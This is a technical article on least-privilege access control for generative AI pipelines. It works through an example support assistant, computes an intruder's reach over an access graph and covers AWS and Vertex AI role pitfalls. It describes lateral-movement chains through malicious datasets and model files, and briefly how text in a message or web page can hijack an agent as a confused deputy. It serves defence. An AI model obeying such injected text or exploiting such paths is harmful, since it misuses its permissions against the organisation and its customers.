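# Least-privilege access for generative AI: who may train, deploy or call a model, and how this limits an intruder's movement

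## The parts of a generative AI system and the idea of least privilege

Least privilege is a computer security principle under which each person and program has only the access that its work requires. Engineers have applied it to operating systems and company networks for half a century. Its application to a generative AI system, which produces text, images or code on request, is less obvious because users see a single chat window while the company runs a chain of separate programs. The central part is the model, a large file of numbers (the weights) that a training program has adjusted using example data. Separate programs clean the data, train the model, test and release it, and run it when a request arrives. Each needs access to something valuable, and an intruder who takes control of one gains that program's access.

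### From raw data to an answer

A hypothetical company sells goods online and wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, and trains it further on its own material. The system has four programs and six data stores that hold what the programs need.

The dataset worker comes first. It takes its input from the raw-data store, where an employee has placed past conversations between customers and support staff and a public collection of questions and answers from the internet. Each night the worker reads these files, converts them to a common format, removes duplicates and customers' names, and writes the result to the prepared-data store.

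An engineer then launches the training job, which runs for some hours on machines with accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that models need). The job reads the prepared data and the downloaded open-weight model, adjusts the weights, and saves the new version in the candidate-models store, next to the original. A candidate is a model that nobody has yet cleared for customers.

The release pipeline, an automated series of steps, clears the candidate model for use. It loads the model, tests it with a set of questions and waits for a person to approve the results. It then signs the file with a cryptographic key, so that other programs can later detect any changes, and copies it to the approved-models store. Together, the candidate and approved stores serve as a *model registry*, which holds the versions of a model and records which ones the company has approved for use.

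Customers deal only with the inference service, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the service looks up that customer's orders in the customer database. It combines the company's standing instructions, the order record and the question into a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and sends the model's answer back. The service gets the database password from the secret store, which holds passwords and keys, including the pipeline's signing key, and releases them only to programs on its list.

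### Identities, roles and credentials

Before a store releases a file, a system must verify who is requesting it (authentication) and whether they are allowed to have it (authorization). People use the few terms for this loosely, and most of the later difficulties depend on what they mean.

An *identity* is a person, program or machine that a system can recognise and grant permissions to. The engineer and the inference service are separate identities. A *permission* is the right to perform one kind of action on one resource or set of resources, such as reading the files in the prepared-data store. Reading and writing are separate permissions, and neighbouring steps may need different ones. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, a request to start a training job requires permission to list, read and write stored files. The request that sets up a trained model for use requires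 only permission to read them, according to AWS's advice on failed jobs.

A *role* is a named set of permissions that an identity can hold or temporarily take on. A "trainer" role, for example, might let an identity read prepared data and write candidate models. In *Authentication and Authorization*, AWS suggests that roles in an AI system might correspond to model training, data science and inference.

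Programs need their own identities because they often work when no person is present. A *service account* is an identity that belongs to a program. The dataset worker, for example, signs in at two in the morning with its own account rather than an employee's. An *execution role* is the role that a job or service runs under. When the engineer launches the training job, the job reads data under its execution role rather than the engineer's role.

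SageMaker AI is the AWS service for training and running models. An engineer who asks it to start a training job names an execution role in the request. SageMaker takes on that role and uses it to access the input data in storage, as AWS describes in *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*. The engineer's own read permissions therefore don't determine what the job can read.

A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves an identity, like the database password that the inference service fetches. A thief who presents a valid credential gets the same access as its owner. Some credentials last for years, but short-lived ones expire within minutes or hours, which limits how long a thief can use them.

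*Lateral movement* is an intruder's progress from the first compromised component to others. For example, an intruder might break into one server, find a password in a file there and use it to sign in to a second server. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many variations on this theft of credentials and sign-in sessions. It also lists a method that needs no credential for the second machine, in which the intruder adds malicious code to a file in shared storage and the code runs when someone opens the file on another machine. The components of the support assistant pass work to one another through shared storage.

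The table below lists the access each of the assistant's components needs to do its work, which may differ from the access its role permits.

| Component | When it runs | Execution role | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset worker | Nightly | Data preparation | Raw data | Prepared data |
| Training job | When an engineer launches it | Training | Prepared data; the open-weight model in candidate models | Candidate models |
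| Release pipeline | When a candidate is ready | Release | Candidate models; the signing key in the secret store | Approved models |
| Inference service | Continuously | Inference | Approved models; customer database; the database password in the secret store | None of the six stores; it sends answers to customers |

### The principle and its two neighbours

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for systems that many people share. Under the sixth, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that because nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, designers had to reduce both the number of flaws and the harm each could do. Least privilege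 mainly limits the harm, since a program that goes wrong can damage only what it can access. They noted that it also helps investigators, because when someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs could have been responsible and need to be audited.

They wrote mainly about accidents and errors, while more recent guidance considers attackers. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC NZ, says in *Principle of least privilege* that giving people only the access they need limits what an attacker can do with a compromised account. Both concerns support the same rule, because neither a bug in a program nor an attacker who hijacks it can use a permission the program doesn't have. In *Security*, AWS extends the rule to every part of a generative AI system, including models, data stores and the endpoints where a running model accepts requests, because this similarly limits the scope of an incident.

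Applying least privilege depends on knowing what the job is. The dataset worker does the same thing every night, so an engineer can list the files it needs. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task, has no such fixed job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. Within that project, the agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. Nobody could have known this before the user typed the request, and the next request may require different access.

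Saltzer and Schroeder thought of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design breaks one, they thought, someone should look closely at why. That approach seems right for AI systems too, because the exact minimum access a job needs is often unknown until it has run a few times.

People often mention least privilege together with separation of duties, a different idea that means dividing a sensitive process so that no single identity can complete it alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives payroll as an example in its glossary entry *SoD*: the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this statically, by declaring two roles in conflict so that no user may hold both, or dynamically, at the moment of use. Under the two-person rule, for example, any authorised user may take the first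 step, and any other authorised user may take the second.

If one engineer's job is both to train the support model and to approve it for release, the company can follow least privilege exactly by giving her only the permissions that job requires. She can still release a tampered model to customers on her own. To prevent that, the company has to change her job by assigning the approval to somebody else.

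Zero trust, the other related idea, concerns when a system checks requests and what it trusts without checking. Many organisations used to concentrate on defending the boundary between their network and the internet, and gave anyone who had signed in broad access to everything inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guidance on the subject, points out that an attacker who gets past such a boundary can then move laterally without hindrance. It compares this to an airport where passengers go through one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoints as close as possible to the individual resources. Requests from inside the company's network must meet the same requirements as those from outside, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.

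Least privilege and zero trust overlap, since Rose and colleagues include least privilege in their definition of zero trust. The distinction is still useful, because checking every request does little good if the permissions are too wide. If the inference service's role covers the entire customer database, an intruder who controls the service can retrieve every customer's records, even with a checkpoint that verifies each request, because the role allows them all. Zero trust also has a limit that matters for a support assistant. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous, public-facing services from their tenets because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, though it may be able to apply some of them to registered customers.

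### Why AI components are exposed footholds

Outsiders supply much of what an AI system processes, which gives an intruder several ways to gain a foothold, the first component under the intruder's control. One way is through a dataset, because some datasets come with their own loading code, and the program that opens the dataset runs it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces an intrusion at that company, which hosts public models and datasets, to a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing worker.

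Model files carry a similar risk. A model usually comes with a configuration file that describes how to load it. The security firm Pluto Security found that a malicious configuration file could make Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library for loading models, import and run an attacker's code without the expected warning. According to VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, the flaw entered the library in late August 2025 and its developers fixed it in March 2026. Pluto said the flaw was exploitable only where users had also installed an optional package, so many installations were probably safe.

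By contrast, an attack through a prompt needs no code and often no technical expertise. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the model in an agent reads untrusted content and decides on actions at the same time. A sentence in a customer's message or in a web page the agent reads can therefore influence what the agent does next. The agent then becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions.

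An intruder who compromises one component of an AI system gains that component's access, which is often considerable. Training and inference run on expensive accelerators, which the intruder can use for their own computations even if the component holds no interesting data, though most components do hold some. AWS's *Permissions*, part of a guide to building a secure machine-learning platform, lists what a processing or training job normally needs to access: encryption keys, logs, data, and the packaged software that the job runs.

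Convenient defaults tend to widen this access further. An engineer who follows AWS's instructions for creating an execution role in its web console gets a role with a ready-made policy (a written set of permissions) attached. AWS describes the permissions in this policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, as "fairly broad" and says they are meant to allow for anything a customer might want to do in SageMaker. The policy does significantly limit which stored files the role can read and write, covering mainly those with "sagemaker" or a similar label in their names. The same instructions include a template for confining a role to two named storage areas.

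A newer ready-made policy has no such restriction on names. On June 4, 2026, AWS introduced AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess for the execution roles of training and processing jobs. It lets a job read and write files in any storage area in the company's account, decrypt stored files with the account's keys, run any of the account's on-demand functions (small programs that start when something calls them), and call any agent the company hosts on AWS's agent service. The policy requires only that these files, functions and agents belong to the same account. Companies don't have to attach it to their jobs, and how many do is unknown.

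## Working out what each component can reach

A component's permissions show only what an intruder who controls it can reach directly. If the dataset worker writes files that the training job later loads, or can read another program's password, an intruder who controls the worker can go further than its role allows. To find out how far, engineers draw the system's identities and stores as a graph and follow the connections outward from the component they assume is compromised.

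### Listing the identities and stores

The company behind the support assistant can start its list with the identities it set up itself: the four programs and their execution roles, the engineer who launches training, the person who approves releases, and whoever administers the cloud account. Cloud providers add other identities, which are easier to overlook. Google Cloud creates service accounts called service agents so that its products can work on a customer's resources, and it often grants them broad permissions across a project. The security firm XM Cyber found two ways for someone with minimal permissions to hijack such accounts through Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. Google answered that the services were "working as intended", so the customer has to include these accounts in its own list.

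Providers also offer inventories. According to Google Cloud's *Choose the services to enable*, Google's AI Protection service lists a customer's models, data sources, endpoints and agents, and identifies agents with excessive permissions.

Programs that download models usually keep a local copy, which is as easy to miss as the service agents. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that an attacker who replaces that copy can have code run at the next load, even though the original stays clean. A cache that several components share therefore belongs on the list of stores.

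For each identity, engineers should record what its role permits, even where the job needs much less.

### Drawing the edges

The identities and stores are the nodes of the access graph. An edge, drawn as an arrow from one node to another, means that an intruder who controls the first can use or control the second. Four kinds of edge cover most of what happens in an AI system.

| Edge | When to draw it | Example |
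|---|---|---|
| Can read or write | The identity's role covers the store | Dataset worker to prepared-data store |
| Can take on the role of | The identity can switch to the role, or start a program that runs under it | Engineer to training role, if she chooses the code the training job runs |
| Can read a credential of | The identity can read another identity's password, key or token | Any program that can read the whole secret store to the account that opens the customer database |
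| Can supply content that the other will execute | The identity can write files that another loads in a way that may run code | Dataset worker to training job |

Role edges often come in chains. An identity may be able to take on role B, and role B may be able to create a small program that runs under a more powerful role C. Nobody granted the identity role C, and role C does not appear in a list of the identity's permissions. CloudFox, a tool for exploring AWS accounts, reports the separate trust relationships in such a chain, but *SkyEye*, a 2025 paper on a rival tool, notes that CloudFox users must join them up by hand.

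The last row of the table describes a *content path*, a route by which one component's output, such as a dataset or model file, can run code in the component that loads it. Whoever writes the output can therefore control the component that reads it. For example, if the training job has permission to read prepared data, anyone who can write that data has a way into the job without stealing its credentials. This risk is easy to miss in a list of permissions. The malicious dataset at Hugging Face used a content path to reach a worker, and the intruder then used credentials harvested from that worker to enter several internal clusters.

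Siddiq and colleagues measured how common one sort of content path is. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading program runs if the user has switched on an option to trust it. The code then has the same privileges as the user's other programs. Of the 2,107,935 model repositories the researchers counted on Hugging Face, 36,697 (1.7%) contained such code, and nearly two-thirds of those were for generating text. The count leaves out weight files in formats that can themselves run code. Engineers who aren't sure whether a loader can execute what it reads should draw the edge until they know it can't.

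### Computing reach

The *reach* of a component is everything an intruder who controls it can read, change or run, directly or through further steps. On the graph, it is the set of nodes that some path of edges connects to the component, following the arrows:

R(c) = { v : a directed path leads from c to v }

A standard procedure, breadth-first search, finds this set:

1. Mark the compromised component as reached and put it on a to-do list.
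2. Take an identity off the list and look at every edge that leaves it.
3. If an edge leads to a node without a mark, mark it. If that node is an identity, add it to the list too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The marked nodes are the reach.

Stores never go on the list because a store does nothing by itself. If a store holds a password, an edge already runs from each identity that can read the store to the identity that owns the password. The search looks at each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to n + m for a graph of n nodes and m edges. Running the search from every node multiplies that time by n, which is still fast for a support assistant but slow for a large company's whole network.

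### The support assistant, worked through

Suppose the company starts by running all four components under one execution role that can read and write everything. Each component can then reach all six stores, which makes 24 component-store pairs. An intruder who takes over any one component can read and write all six stores.

Roles this wide exist in practice. Aqua Security, a cloud security firm, found that a quick-setup option in SageMaker created an execution role that could read and write every storage area in the account, including those where other AWS services keep their scripts. SecurityBuzz's *AWS Defaults Could Lead to Service Takeover* summarises Aqua's demonstration, in which a malicious model imported from Hugging Face used the role to plant code in the storage of Glue, AWS's data-preparation service, and spread from there. AWS narrowed the default roles after Aqua reported the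 problem, but its newer AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess policy is just as wide.

The company now gives each component its own role, limited to the stores it works with.

| Component | Stores its role covers | Further stores if content paths are open | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset worker | Raw data, prepared data | Candidate models, approved models, customer database | 5 |
| Training job | Prepared data, candidate models | Approved models, customer database | 4 |
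| Release pipeline | Candidate models, approved models | Customer database | 3 |
| Inference service | Approved models, customer database | None | 2 |
| All four | 8 pairs | 6 pairs | 14 |

The secret store is no longer counted because the pipeline can now fetch only its signing key, and the inference service only its database password. The key is used to release models and the password opens the customer database, and the table already includes both the model store and that database.

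Direct access has fallen from 24 pairs to 8, but the true figure is 14 if datasets and model files can run code when a program loads them. For example, an intruder in the dataset worker can write a malicious dataset to the prepared-data store. The training job loads it and runs the intruder's code under the training role, and that code saves a malicious model among the candidates. When the pipeline loads the model to test it, the code can sign and publish any model. The inference service then loads the published model, which gives the intruder access to the customer database even though the dataset worker's role has no permission on it.

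The drop from 24 to 14 also makes splitting the shared role look more effective than it is. An intruder in any of the four components can still reach the customer database, the most sensitive store in the system, though this now takes more steps and may mean waiting days for an engineer to launch a training job. The main improvement is that only the worker can now reach the raw data.

Closing the content paths, so that the training job, the pipeline and the inference service load files without executing anything in them, brings the total down to 8. This would have achieved nothing while the four programs still shared one role, because every component could reach all six stores directly. The change can also prevent some models from loading. Many models come in pickle, a Python file format that can run code, and *PickleBall* (2025) reports that 15% of the Hugging Face repositories offering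 only pickle files contain a model that the leading restricted loader cannot open.

The pipeline only needs to read the candidate-models store. If its role can also write there, an intruder in the pipeline can replace the downloaded open-weight model, which the training job loads at its next run. With content paths open, the pipeline's reach then grows from 3 stores to 4, and the total from 14 to 15.

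The graph should also include outsiders. The raw data contains a public collection from the internet, so if the worker's own loader can run code, anyone who edits that collection has a content path to the worker. A stranger with no account at the company can then reach the same five stores as the worker.

### Choosing which edge to cut

A company that can't close all three content paths at once can decide which to close first by recalculating the total with each one removed. Closing either the path from the worker to the training job or the path from the pipeline to the inference service lowers the total from 14 to 11. Closing the middle path, from the training job to the pipeline, lowers it the most, to 10, because this separates the first two components from the last two.

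A company that cares mainly about the customer database would instead close the path into the inference service, so that only the inference service can reach the database. Closing the middle path would leave the pipeline able to reach it too. Counting pairs gives a store of public questions the same weight as a store of home addresses, so it makes sense to count the sensitive stores separately.

On larger graphs, choosing edges one at a time can miss the best set to cut. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, studied this problem for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts in Windows networks. In their model, the defender can cut a fixed number of edges, and the attacker then takes the shortest remaining route to the chief administrator's account. The problem is NP-hard, which means that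 no known method is fast on every graph. If the graph is a tree, repeatedly cutting the single best edge gives the best answer, but real networks have exceptions to the tree structure that create alternative routes.

In a small example from Guo and colleagues, three entry accounts lead to one node, from which two routes lead on to the administrator's account. The defender can cut two edges, but not the last edge on either route. Cutting only one route achieves nothing, because the attacker takes the other, so the one-at-a-time method cuts off two of the entry accounts instead and leaves the third with a way in. Cutting both routes where they leave the shared node would have stopped every attack. Guo and colleagues assume that each step has a 5% chance of failing, which gives the attacker an average success rate of 86% before any cuts, 29% after the one-at-a-time cuts and zero after the best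 cuts.

Some edges in an attack graph can't be cut because people need that access to do their jobs. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) adds that cutting the others takes work, since someone may have to audit an access before revoking it. Even an optimal list of cuts is of little use if an administrator rejects most of them.

### Heat-ray

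In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) describe a system they built at Microsoft to address that difficulty. It is meant to counter what they named the identity snowball attack, in which an intruder takes over one machine, uses the accounts of people logged in there to take over every machine those people administer, and repeats the process on each.

Their graph has machines, accounts and security groups as nodes. Edges record that an account logged in to a machine, that an account belongs to a group, or that an account or group has administrator rights on a machine. Data from one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007 produced 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 edges.

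Heat-ray looks for a sparse cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. It estimates the benefit of removing an edge by counting how many shortest paths cross it. An exact calculation would take far too long, so Heat-ray samples up to 1,000 starting points and finishes in about a minute. It then shows an administrator 900 proposals, each for a single edge or a group of edges, such as all of one security group's administrator rights. The administrator marks some to cut and some to keep.

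Heat-ray uses those marks to estimate how much disruption each cut would cause. If an administrator agrees to a cut, the disruption c(e) must be lower than the benefit b(e), and if they refuse, it must be higher. Heat-ray models the disruption from cutting an edge as a weighted sum of twelve simple features, all of them counts of neighbouring accounts, groups and machines. It fits the weights so that b(e) − c(e) is at least 1 for accepted cuts and at most −1 for refused ones. It then uses the new estimates to make another 900 proposals, which should be closer to what the administrator will accept.

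Before any cuts, an intruder who started on any one of 981 out of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could reach more than 1,000 others. The number of such starting machines fell to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten, a fall of 96%. The first round needed only 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from large groups, some with thousands of members, and the other 69 changed automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with a powerful account. Over the ten rounds, the reviewer accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals in under three hours.

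Simpler rules did much worse with the same number of proposals. Dunagan and colleagues tried removing rights from the groups with the most members and machines combined, which left more than 503 of the 1,000 starting machines dangerous. Restricting the most powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 776, and doing both left more than 240. Both rules use information about a group or account in isolation, but the number of paths through an edge depends on the whole graph.

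The figures describe one organisation and come from recalculating its graph with the accepted edges removed. The researchers judged which changes were practical using guidelines they wrote after working with the organisation's administrators. They report no test of the result against an attacker. Still, the comparison with the simpler rules is a good reason not to start with the role in an AI system that has the most permissions, because a role with few permissions in the middle of a content path may matter more.

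### What current tools calculate

BloodHound, the best-known descendant of Heat-ray, finds the shortest path from an entry account to the chief administrator's account. Guo and colleagues note that before it existed, attackers explored a network more or less aimlessly. Attackers and defenders now both use it, so an access graph needs to be guarded. Dunagan and colleagues described their data as a map for compromising the organisation's machines.

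The large cloud providers now run similar calculations for their customers. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* describes a simulation in which a virtual attacker starts from the public internet and tries known methods against a model of the customer's account. A resource's score is roughly the percentage of simulated attacks that reach it, multiplied by a priority of 10, 5 or 1 that the customer assigns. The simulation also distinguishes steps that need one foothold from steps that need two at once, such as a password and access to the right network. Breadth-first search treats every edge as sufficient by itself, so it overstates reach when a step needs two footholds.

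Google's tool covers Vertex AI datasets, models, training pipelines and hosted agents. However, it calculates paths only to resources on a high-value list. By default, that list includes models and agents but not training pipelines, so a customer who wants to know who can reach a training pipeline has to add it to the list.

Microsoft's equivalent also highlights choke points, where many paths meet on the way to an important asset, and shows what an attacker could reach from each, according to *Overview of attack paths*. In its cloud version, paths also begin at an entry point outside the organisation, and Microsoft scans to check that outsiders can actually reach it, which keeps the list of paths short. Neither provider's tool therefore starts where this section does, from a component that has already been compromised for whatever reason, so the tools complement the reach calculation but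 don't replace it.

AI agents have made "can take on the role of" edges harder to find. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes an employee who may use an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The agent signs in to other systems with the credentials of the colleague who made it. The colleague has legitimate access to those systems, but the employee has none. Each setting looks reasonable on its own page, but together they let the employee act through the colleague's account. If the agent is public, anyone with the link can do the same.

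Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound Enterprise. The post announces a product but also discloses its gaps. The new version draws an "acts as" edge only where it can confirm how the agent signs in, and it does not yet draw several other relationships, including who shares a connection.

### When several agents combine their permissions

A content path between ordinary programs needs a file that runs code. An agent reads text and decides what to do next, so text alone may be enough to create a path to it. Any store that one agent writes to and another reads from is therefore a possible content path, and a safe file format won't close it.

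Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, builds a graph in which one agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, because even a one-way instruction brings back an answer that may contain instructions. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of all actions open to it and to every agent it can influence, directly or through others. It is calculated the same way as reach.

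To keep the graph readable, Parisel draws an edge only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions on different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit containing both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. Two highly sensitive resources within Finance are 0.055 apart. If one is in Finance and the other in Engineering, the distance is 0.219.

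A system passes Parisel's test if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, someone has explicitly allowed every edge, and no pair of agents combines in certain dangerous ways. In one worked case, an agent in Finance can write wire transfers and also write to an authorisation queue. Another agent reads the queue and can read a release manifest in Engineering. Each agent stays well inside the distance limit of 0.5, and someone reviewing either agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong. But entries in the queue unlock access to the manifest, so the Finance agent can both grant the permission and influence the agent that benefits from it.

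The theory is a screening method, and nobody yet knows how many false alarms it raises. Parisel's example is invented, and the model leaves out time, the order of actions and the difference between reading a resource and deleting it. People also have to supply the organisation chart, the sensitivity labels and the list of what each approval unlocks. I expect most companies to find the basic idea of searching the graph across agents more useful than the distances.

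*Bounded Agents* (2026) limits reach by design. If each agent in a chain of delegation can pass on only part of its own permissions, and draws on a limited budget for risky actions, then no agent has a larger reach than the one above it. The proof is a short induction, since a subset of a subset is still a subset. The guarantee covers what each agent was granted, so it holds only if the infrastructure enforces these limits at every step.

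### Gaps in the graph

A search follows only the edges in the graph, so it misses any route opened by an unknown software flaw. The flaw that lets the intruder in does not affect the result, because the search assumes from the start that a component has been compromised. But the search can miss what the intruder reaches through a later flaw, such as one that lets a program break out onto the machine it shares with another. Google's simulation leaves out unknown flaws, as well as known ones that show no sign of having been exploited, and Google Cloud warns that a score of zero does not mean zero risk. Engineers can get some idea of the exposure by adding an edge that might exist, such as one between two programs on the same machine, and running the search again.

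Credentials turn up in places where no inventory lists them. Siddiq and colleagues scanned the custom loading code on Hugging Face and found 10,097 apparent passwords written into it. Such scanners match patterns and raise false alarms, so the number of working passwords is surely lower. But any password that works lets everyone who can download the file reach the account it opens.

Inventories also go out of date. Google's simulation runs about every six hours, and changing permissions does not trigger a new run. Microsoft cautions that its paths may not represent an organisation whose data is incomplete. Dunagan and colleagues allowed for changes in logins by keeping every login they observed as a permanent edge, assuming that people who log in to a machine once will do so again.

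Permissions that come and go are harder to handle. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, describes a service account that has repeatedly held full ownership but can only read on the day of the audit, so a snapshot rates it as low-risk. In data from a large organisation on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, Parisel found such cycles recurring across 18 separate observation periods, and argues for rating each account by the highest level in its cycle. If the support assistant's release pipeline receives administrator rights for every quarterly upgrade, the company should either give it an administrator's edges on the graph all year or recalculate its reach whenever its rights change.

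## Restricting who may prepare data and train models

The reach figures for the support assistant are valid only if each program runs under the role the company designed for it. They no longer hold if an engineer can start a training job under the inference service's role or have the job save its output somewhere else. On most cloud platforms, whoever starts a job makes these choices in the request. The company therefore has to decide who may start a job, which execution role the job gets, which data it may read, where it may write, and whether it may use the internet.

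### Starting a job

In the example, only the engineer needs permission to launch training jobs, and only a nightly schedule needs permission to launch the dataset worker. The administrator who creates storage areas, encryption keys and user profiles for data scientists needs neither permission, according to AWS's *Permissions management*, a white paper Amazon now keeps for historical reference.

Ready-made groupings are often coarser than this. Google Cloud's *Recommended user groups and Identity and Access Management roles for generative AI* divides the people who work with Vertex AI into administrators, viewers and users. Users can use every Vertex AI resource, so people who prepare data and people who deploy models are in the same group. Google Cloud offers the groups as a starting point and tells customers to consider where they need finer roles.

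On AWS, each kind of job has its own permission, such as `sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob` for training and `sagemaker:CreateProcessingJob` for data preparation. A company that restricts one has to consider the others, because an engineer who can no longer start training jobs but can still start processing jobs can keep running her own code under an execution role. AWS lists 17 kinds of request in which the caller passes SageMaker a role, including requests to create a notebook, set up a model for use, and try many training settings at once.

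### Choosing the execution role

When the engineer names an execution role in her request, AWS checks whether she has the `iam:PassRole` permission for that role. AWS illustrates the danger with a user called Alice, who has no access to stored files. If Alice can pass a role that has access, the service that receives the role can work on those files for her. A training service also runs whatever code its user supplies, so anyone who can start a job and choose its code and role effectively has that role's permissions.

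Suppose the company gives the engineer this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"}
      },
      "Resource": "*"
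    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets her start any training job. The second lets her pass a role, on condition that SageMaker is the service that receives it. The condition restricts the service but not the role, and the asterisk in the last line covers every role in the account. The corrected policy replaces that line with the full name of the one role she needs:

```json
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/support-training"
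```

AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* sets out three requirements for a service to use a role that someone passes to it. The person must have `iam:PassRole` for the role, the role's trust policy (the list of who may take it on) must include the service, and the person and the role must belong to the same account. The engineer's effective permissions are her own plus those of every role that meets all three requirements:

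E = P ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ

Here P stands for her own permissions and R₁ to Rₖ for the permissions of the k roles she can pass. This example assumes that she has no storage permissions of her own and that all four components of the support assistant run on SageMaker, so all four roles trust it. Then k is 4 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

| Store | First policy (any role) | Corrected policy (training role only) |
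|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Read | None |
| Prepared data | Read, write | Read |
| Candidate models | Read, write | Read, write |
| Approved models | Read, write | None |
| Customer database | Read | None |
| Secret store | Signing key, database password | None |

The first policy gives her some access to all six stores without mentioning storage. A reviewer who checked just her own permissions would see only that she can start training jobs. The corrected policy leaves her with access to two stores, though open content paths would extend her access beyond those, as they do for the training job itself.

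She still has the training role's access, because she chooses the code that runs under it. If the company wants her to train on customers' conversations without being able to read them, it must also prevent her from changing the code. The AWS white paper describes such an arrangement for production systems, where the training pipeline runs on a schedule and people have no notebook access.

Companies with many roles can't easily list each one in a policy. AWS suggests grouping roles under a common path or name prefix and letting developers pass only the roles in that group. This is safe only if developers can't add a powerful role to the group themselves, so AWS recommends requiring a permissions boundary, which limits what a role can do, on any role they create there. AWS warns against using tags to control which roles people can pass, because this doesn't work reliably.

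The trust policy offers a second safeguard. If the release pipeline ran on a different service and its role trusted only that service, the engineer could not pass the role to SageMaker even under the first policy. Trust policies can't separate the training role from the inference role, because all SageMaker execution roles have the same trust policy.

Passing a role also creates no separate entry in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. An investigator has to look at the entries for the jobs, which record the role each one received.

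Some of AWS's own sample policies allow any role to be passed to SageMaker. One, for notebooks that start training jobs, has a tightened alternative that limits storage access to named files but still lets the notebook pass any role. In the support assistant's account, the notebook's user could therefore reach all six stores. Another sample, in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI identity-based policy examples*, also lets people who use the web console create roles and attach any policy to a role. With these permissions, they can give a new role full control of the account and then run code under it.

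### AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, from its text

The AWS console attaches the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy to new SageMaker execution roles, and security companies often cite the policy as an example of excessive access. Orca Security, which sells cloud security tools, writes that it allows every action on every storage area and every container repository (a store of packaged software), and lets its holder pass any role. Version 27 of the policy, which AWS's *AmazonSageMakerFullAccess* dates to December 4, 2024, gives narrower access to storage and container repositories than Orca describes.

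| Resource | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Stored files | Read, write and delete if the name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue"; read if the file has one of two tags; list the contents of any storage area |
| Container repositories | Download from any; upload to or delete only those with "sagemaker" in the name |
| Secrets | Read and create those whose names begin with "AmazonSageMaker-"; read those with a SageMaker tag |
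| SageMaker | Almost every action, including training, deploying, deleting and calling models |
| Roles | Pass any role to SageMaker; pass roles with "AmazonSageMaker" in the name to three other services |

AWS also overstates the access the policy gives to its secret store. It describes the access as full, but the policy's text covers only secrets with certain names or tags.

Orca Security is right that the holder can pass any role, at least to SageMaker, and this weakens the other limits. The holder can read a file with an ordinary name by starting a job under a role that has access to it. For example, if another role in the account has the newer AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess policy, the holder can use that role to read and write every storage area.

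The risk is greater when AmazonSageMakerFullAccess is attached to an execution role, as the console does, because a job running under that role can then start other jobs. An intruder who enters the support assistant's training job through a malicious dataset could start a second job under the inference role and use the database password to open the customer database. Closing the content paths between the later components would not stop this attack, because it doesn't require a malicious model to get through the release pipeline.

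AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, as published by AWS, does not have this problem because it contains no permission to start jobs or pass roles. It does let a job call any of the account's on-demand functions. Each function runs under its own role, so these functions belong on the access graph.

A company that relies on either policy also accepts future changes to it. AWS sometimes adds permissions to its ready-made policies to support new features but does not remove any, and each addition affects everyone who has the policy. AWS acknowledges that writing a narrower policy takes time and expertise, but the company then controls when that policy changes.

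### Default identities on Vertex AI

A similar problem arose on Google's Vertex AI without anyone having to choose a role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *ModeLeak* in November 2024 that custom training jobs, in which the customer supplies the code, ran by default as one of Google's service agents. That agent could read, write, create and delete storage areas throughout the customer's project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It could also list the project's service accounts.

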